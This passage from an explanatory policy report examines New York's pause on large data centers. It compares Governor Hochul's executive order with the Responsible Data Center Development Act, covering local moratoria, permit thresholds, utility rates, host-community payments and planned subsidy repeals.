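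The town of York, in Livingston County, has proposed a data center law with no minimum size, so it would cover facilities under 50 MW that the order leaves out. It would apply to any facility used primarily to house and run computer servers, including cryptocurrency mines, but not to a small server room that serves another business on the same premises. The town held a public hearing on the law the day Hochul signed the order. The town attorney, Dwight Kanyuck, told residents that the order would not cover anything under 50 MW, according to the minutes in Town of York's *Public Hearing* (2026). No company had approached the town about a data center.

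York's proposal would also freeze applications that developers had already filed. Orangetown's moratorium does not apply to DataBank's expansion, which was already before the planning board, as Guerra (2026) reported in *Hudson Valley residents dissatisfied with data center moratorium*. Neither the state's pause nor the town's therefore covers the 15 MW project. The planning board's environmental review is the main protection left for residents who want to stop it.

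A town cannot keep extending a moratorium to avoid a decision. Cuddy & Feder says courts look for a reasonable and fixed period, a valid public purpose, a problem that affects the public at large, and proper procedure. The firm thinks many towns fail this test because they use moratoria as bans and never do the planning meant to justify them. York's draft allows up to two six-month extensions and requires the town board to study where data centers could go and what limits they should meet. When a resident suggested starting with a ban, the town said it would need evidence first.

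Dryden went through that process and still banned data centers. Its town board voted unanimously to change the zoning code after an 18-month moratorium that it had briefly extended, according to 607 News Now's *Dryden Town Board bans data centers* (2026). The ban applies to data centers of any size, making it much stricter than either the order or the bill.

But each town's rules apply only within its borders, while a data center's demand affects the grid beyond them. St. Lawrence County's legislators passed a resolution on June 1 urging every municipality in the county to consider a moratorium. In September the town board in Massena, in the same county, voted 3–2 to clear the way for the 635 MW project, according to New York Almanack's *Officials Clear Path for Controversial Massena Data Center* (2026). The order can still delay that project if it needs a discretionary DEC permit, but it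 would not delay the project if the developer were proposing 45 MW.

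## Laws that would change these terms

The Legislature has already passed a bill that could extend the pause to smaller data centers. The Responsible Data Center Development Act (S10642/A11560) passed the Senate 44 to 16 and the Assembly 102 to 39 on June 4, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. Each house introduced its own copy, but LegiScan's *Legislative Research* shows that the Senate substituted the Assembly's copy for its own on the day of the vote, so A11560 is the one that goes to Hochul.

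TechInformed's *New York may temporarily freeze new large data centers* gives the Senate vote as 43–17. By either count, the bill had the two-thirds of each house (42 senators and 100 Assembly members) needed to override a veto. But New York's legislators rarely override a governor, and they would have to do it before January, when the newly elected Legislature takes office and unfinished bills die.

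### What the bill requires at each size

The bill sorts data centers by peak demand. That is clearer than the order's "can consume", although the bill doesn't specify how long a peak has to last. The text published by the New York State Senate has three thresholds:

| Peak demand | What the bill would require |
|---|---|
| 1 MW or more | Meeting state goals for energy efficiency |
| 5 MW or more | Buying renewable power; following wage, apprenticeship and American steel rules during construction |
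| 20 MW or more | Waiting out the one-year permit pause; holding a public hearing; paying separate utility rates; funding programs for the host community |

Under the bill's text, the efficiency goals apply to every data center that meets its definition, which starts at 1 MW, so a bank with a 2 MW server building would have to comply. The sponsor's summary, in the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026), instead gives the threshold as 5 MW. Existing data centers would have two years to comply. Burns (2026) noted in *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation* that the bill could affect existing facilities, which the order mostly leaves alone.

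The renewable targets would also apply to existing sites. A data center of 5 MW or more would have to get a third of its electricity from renewable sources starting in 2030, two-thirds from 2035 and 90 percent from 2040. A site drawing a constant 50 MW would need 146,000 MWh of renewable electricity a year from 2030 and 394,200 MWh from 2040. Each data center would also have to generate as much renewable power on its own land as is feasible.

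Unlike Earthjustice's proposal, the bill does not require the power to come from new sources. Its definition of renewable energy, taken from an existing law, includes hydroelectric dams but not nuclear plants.

### Rates, hearings and payments to towns

Under the bill, utilities would have to set separate rates for large data centers that cover the full cost of serving them, and have those rates in force by June 1, 2030. They may have to act sooner, because once the bill is signed, the PSC could not approve any utility's rate change unless the proposal included the separate rates. For example, a utility that wanted to raise household rates in 2027 would have to include data center rates in its proposal. Water suppliers would face similar requirements.

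The PSC would also have to charge large data centers for any rise in the market price of electricity that they cause. Suppose they use 10 million MWh a year and raise the average price by $1 per MWh, as in the earlier example. Other customers, who use the remaining 140 million MWh, would then pay $140 million more. To recover that amount, the PSC would have to charge the data centers $14 for each MWh they use. To get the $1 figure, it would have to estimate what the price would have been without the data centers, and their owners would surely dispute the estimate.

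The trade group NetChoice objects that the bill singles out data centers for reviews that comparable industrial facilities don't face. It has a point about the grid, since a 100 MW chip factory also needs a bigger substation and raises the market price of electricity. But the group is wrong to call the bill a blanket ban, because the pause lasts a year and the rules that follow set conditions for building.

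One of those conditions is a public hearing in the host community, which the company would have to hold at its own expense at least three months before DEC issues any approval for a large data center. Residents would get 30 days' notice, with details of the project's expected energy and water use and the tax breaks it has received or applied for. The hearing requirement has no end date.

The bill would require payments to host communities, whereas the state's framework of $1 million per megawatt is only advisory. Each new large data center, and each existing site that adds 20 MW or more, would have to fund local infrastructure such as broadband and drinking water systems, measures to prevent harm to local water, and heat pumps, solar panels or batteries for residents. The bill doesn't include a dollar amount, so the PSC would start a proceeding within 90 days to set one, considering what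 residents want and how much power and water the site will use.

A town could therefore get less than the framework recommends, but it would not have to rely on its own negotiating skill. Reinvent Albany's objection to paying for benefits that go to individual residents would also apply to the heat pumps.

### How the bill compares with the order

| | The order | The bill |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the pause | 50 MW | 20 MW |
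| Permits paused | DEC's discretionary permits for construction or expansion | All new DEC approvals, including registrations |
| End point | When DPS submits the final GEIS and findings statement | One year after the bill takes effect |
| Projects already under way | Exempt if DEC had determined the application complete before July 14 | Exempt if construction began on or before the day the bill takes effect |
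| Lead agency for the study | DPS | DEC |
| Could a later governor undo it alone? | Yes, by signing another order | No, the Legislature would have to repeal or amend it |

The order and the bill also stop DEC at different stages. The order tells DEC to leave applications undecided, while the bill only bars it from issuing the approvals. Under the bill alone, DEC could spend the year reviewing an application and grant the permit as soon as the pause ended.

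The bill takes effect when Hochul signs it, so a late signing would lengthen the pause for the biggest projects. If she signed on December 15, 2026, DEC could not issue new approvals to large data centers until December 15, 2027. Even if DPS finished its review by July 2027, as Hochul expects, a 300 MW project would wait another five months unless its construction had already begun.

DEC's study could come even later, because the bill gives DEC 18 months to finish its environmental impact report. In this example, that deadline would fall in June 2028, six months after permits could resume. The bill allows this long partly because the public would get at least 120 days to comment on a draft, with hearings in five regions.

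The bill does settle some choices that the PSC's draft scope leaves open. DEC would have to report noise at regular intervals from the property line out to half a mile, and examine effects on disadvantaged communities and Indigenous nations within ten miles. It would also have to add up the public money that data centers receive. But the report would end in recommendations for new laws and regulations, and the bill does not make it a GEIS, so a developer probably couldn't use it to avoid a later SEQRA review. The study DPS is preparing might allow that.

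### Projects that only one of them would stop

Both measures would cover most of the large proposals. According to Gonzalez's summary, NYISO's queue has 28 large data centers with a combined demand of 9,682 MW, an average of about 346 MW each. The measures differ in how they treat smaller sites and projects that are partly built or partly approved.

The order lets a 30 MW data center proceed. But if Hochul signs the bill before construction starts, DEC could not issue the project any new approval for a year. Moving into an old factory and limiting the generators to qualify for an air registration would not help, because the bill blocks registrations too. The bill would also block new DEC approvals for the 60 MW factory conversion described earlier, which avoids the order because it needs only ministerial approvals.

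The bill's pause would not apply to a half-built 70 MW data center that still lacks an air permit, but the order's pause already does. Nothing in the bill cancels the order, so the owner would still have to wait for DPS unless Hochul changed the order when she signed the bill. The owner might also have to hold a hearing, because the bill's exemption for projects under construction covers the pause but not the section on hearings. That section refers to "proposed" data centers, however, so the owner could argue that it doesn't cover one already being built.

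The bill and the order also differ on changes to existing permits. The bill lets DEC modify a permit it has already issued, while the order may pause a modification that is part of an expansion. If TeraWulf's affiliate in Lansing asked to use its lake water permit for cooling, the bill would not prevent DEC from approving the request, but the order probably would.

As long as both are in force, a project has to satisfy both. An exemption in one does not let a project proceed if the other blocks it.

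### Has Hochul signed it?

Hochul had not signed the bill as of December 4, 2026, but she appears to have decided to. She opposed the idea in May, when she told reporters, "I'm not talking about a flat-out moratorium" (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause*). By October the order was a centerpiece of her reelection campaign. She won easily in November, and a veto would have been somewhat hard to explain after that campaign.

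The bill moved slowly. The day after Hochul signed the order, Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026) described her as still negotiating over broader legislation. *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* (Hughes, 2026) reported that the bill was one of more than 750 the Legislature passed this year and was still waiting for her in September. On December 2, Dalban reported that it was on its way to her desk.

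Two days later Hochul published an op-ed about data centers. In a response the same day, Earthjustice applauded her for "indicating she will sign" the bill and for planning to end the New York Power Authority's subsidies for data centers. She also repeated her plan to make large data centers provide their own power or pay a premium.

Earthjustice's statement mentions no date or conditions for the signing and leaves open whether the governor would accept the bill as passed. Her intention to sign does not make the bill law, so developers deciding whether to start construction can't yet treat the 20 MW threshold as settled.

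Hochul's plan for powering new data centers may have become looser since she first announced it. *Hochul targets data centers over cost concerns* (French, 2026) reports that in January she said new data centers should pay more or bring their own "clean energy". Earthjustice's account of the op-ed mentions data centers' own power but doesn't specify clean energy, so that power could include gas.

Once the bill reaches Hochul, New York's constitution gives her 10 days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. If she does neither, it becomes law. If the Legislature has adjourned for good, she has 30 days, and the bill does not become law unless she signs it. A bill that reached her in late December could then wait until January for a decision.

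### Signing a bill on agreed changes

A New York governor can sign or veto an ordinary bill but cannot edit it. The Legislature is usually out of session by December, so the governor's staff and legislative leaders often negotiate changes. The governor then signs the original bill, and in the new year the Legislature passes a second bill that makes the changes. People in Albany call the second bill a chapter amendment, because each new law becomes a numbered chapter in that year's laws.

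The changes that legislative leaders agree to before the governor signs a bill can be large. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul signed it that December after legislative leaders agreed to lower the limits to $1 million and $3 million.

Hochul's office said in July that the data center bill needed more work, so a chapter amendment is likely. Neither she nor legislative leaders appear to have published any agreed changes. An obvious change would be to raise the 20 MW threshold to 50 MW to match the order. Hochul might also want the one-year pause to count from July 14, which would keep her promise to developers that the pause would last no more than a year.

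The two environmental studies overlap, and an amendment could let DEC rely on the one DPS has already begun. That would save time and money, but it would weaken DEC's control, which is much of what environmental groups like about the bill. Legislators might also add the order's exemptions for hospitals and private universities to the bill.

Until the Legislature passes the amendment, the original text is the law. Suppose Hochul signed the bill in December on the understanding that the threshold would rise to 50 MW, and the amendment passed in March. For about three months, DEC could not give a 30 MW project any new approval, even though everyone involved had agreed to exempt it. The amendment would need a majority in each house, and its details could still change.

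### Sales tax and state power in 2027

Hochul plans to pursue legislation in 2027 that would repeal sales tax exemptions for large data centers and end their state-subsidized power. Earthjustice says she has indicated support for eliminating all state subsidies for data centers. On subsidies, the June bill would only require DEC to report how much data centers receive.

The tax exemption matters because a data center's equipment costs so much. Combined state and local sales tax is 8 percent in much of New York, so a company that buys $1 billion of servers without an exemption owes $80 million. It owes tax again when it replaces them, and companies often replace AI chips after about five years.

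Since 2000, New York has charged no sales tax on equipment for data centers that host websites. Local industrial development agencies can separately exempt purchases by projects they support. If legislators repealed only the statewide exemption, a developer could still ask a local agency for the same benefit. The effect on a project like the one at STAMP would therefore depend on the repeal's wording. Legislators would also have to decide whether the repeal covered companies that had already bought land or signed agreements expecting the exemption.

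The subsidized power comes from the state-owned New York Power Authority, which runs large hydroelectric dams at Niagara Falls and Massena. It sells some of its electricity cheaply to businesses that promise jobs or investment. If a data center bought a constant 100 MW at $20 per MWh below the market price, it would save about $17.5 million a year. A factory using the same amount of power would usually employ far more people.

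Hochul may not need the Legislature for all of this. The authority's trustees, whom the governor nominates, approve many of its power sales, so they could stop offering discounts to new data centers on their own. A law would prevent later trustees from restoring the discounts. Existing contracts are harder to end early, and a data center that lost its discount could still buy power from its local utility at the ordinary price.
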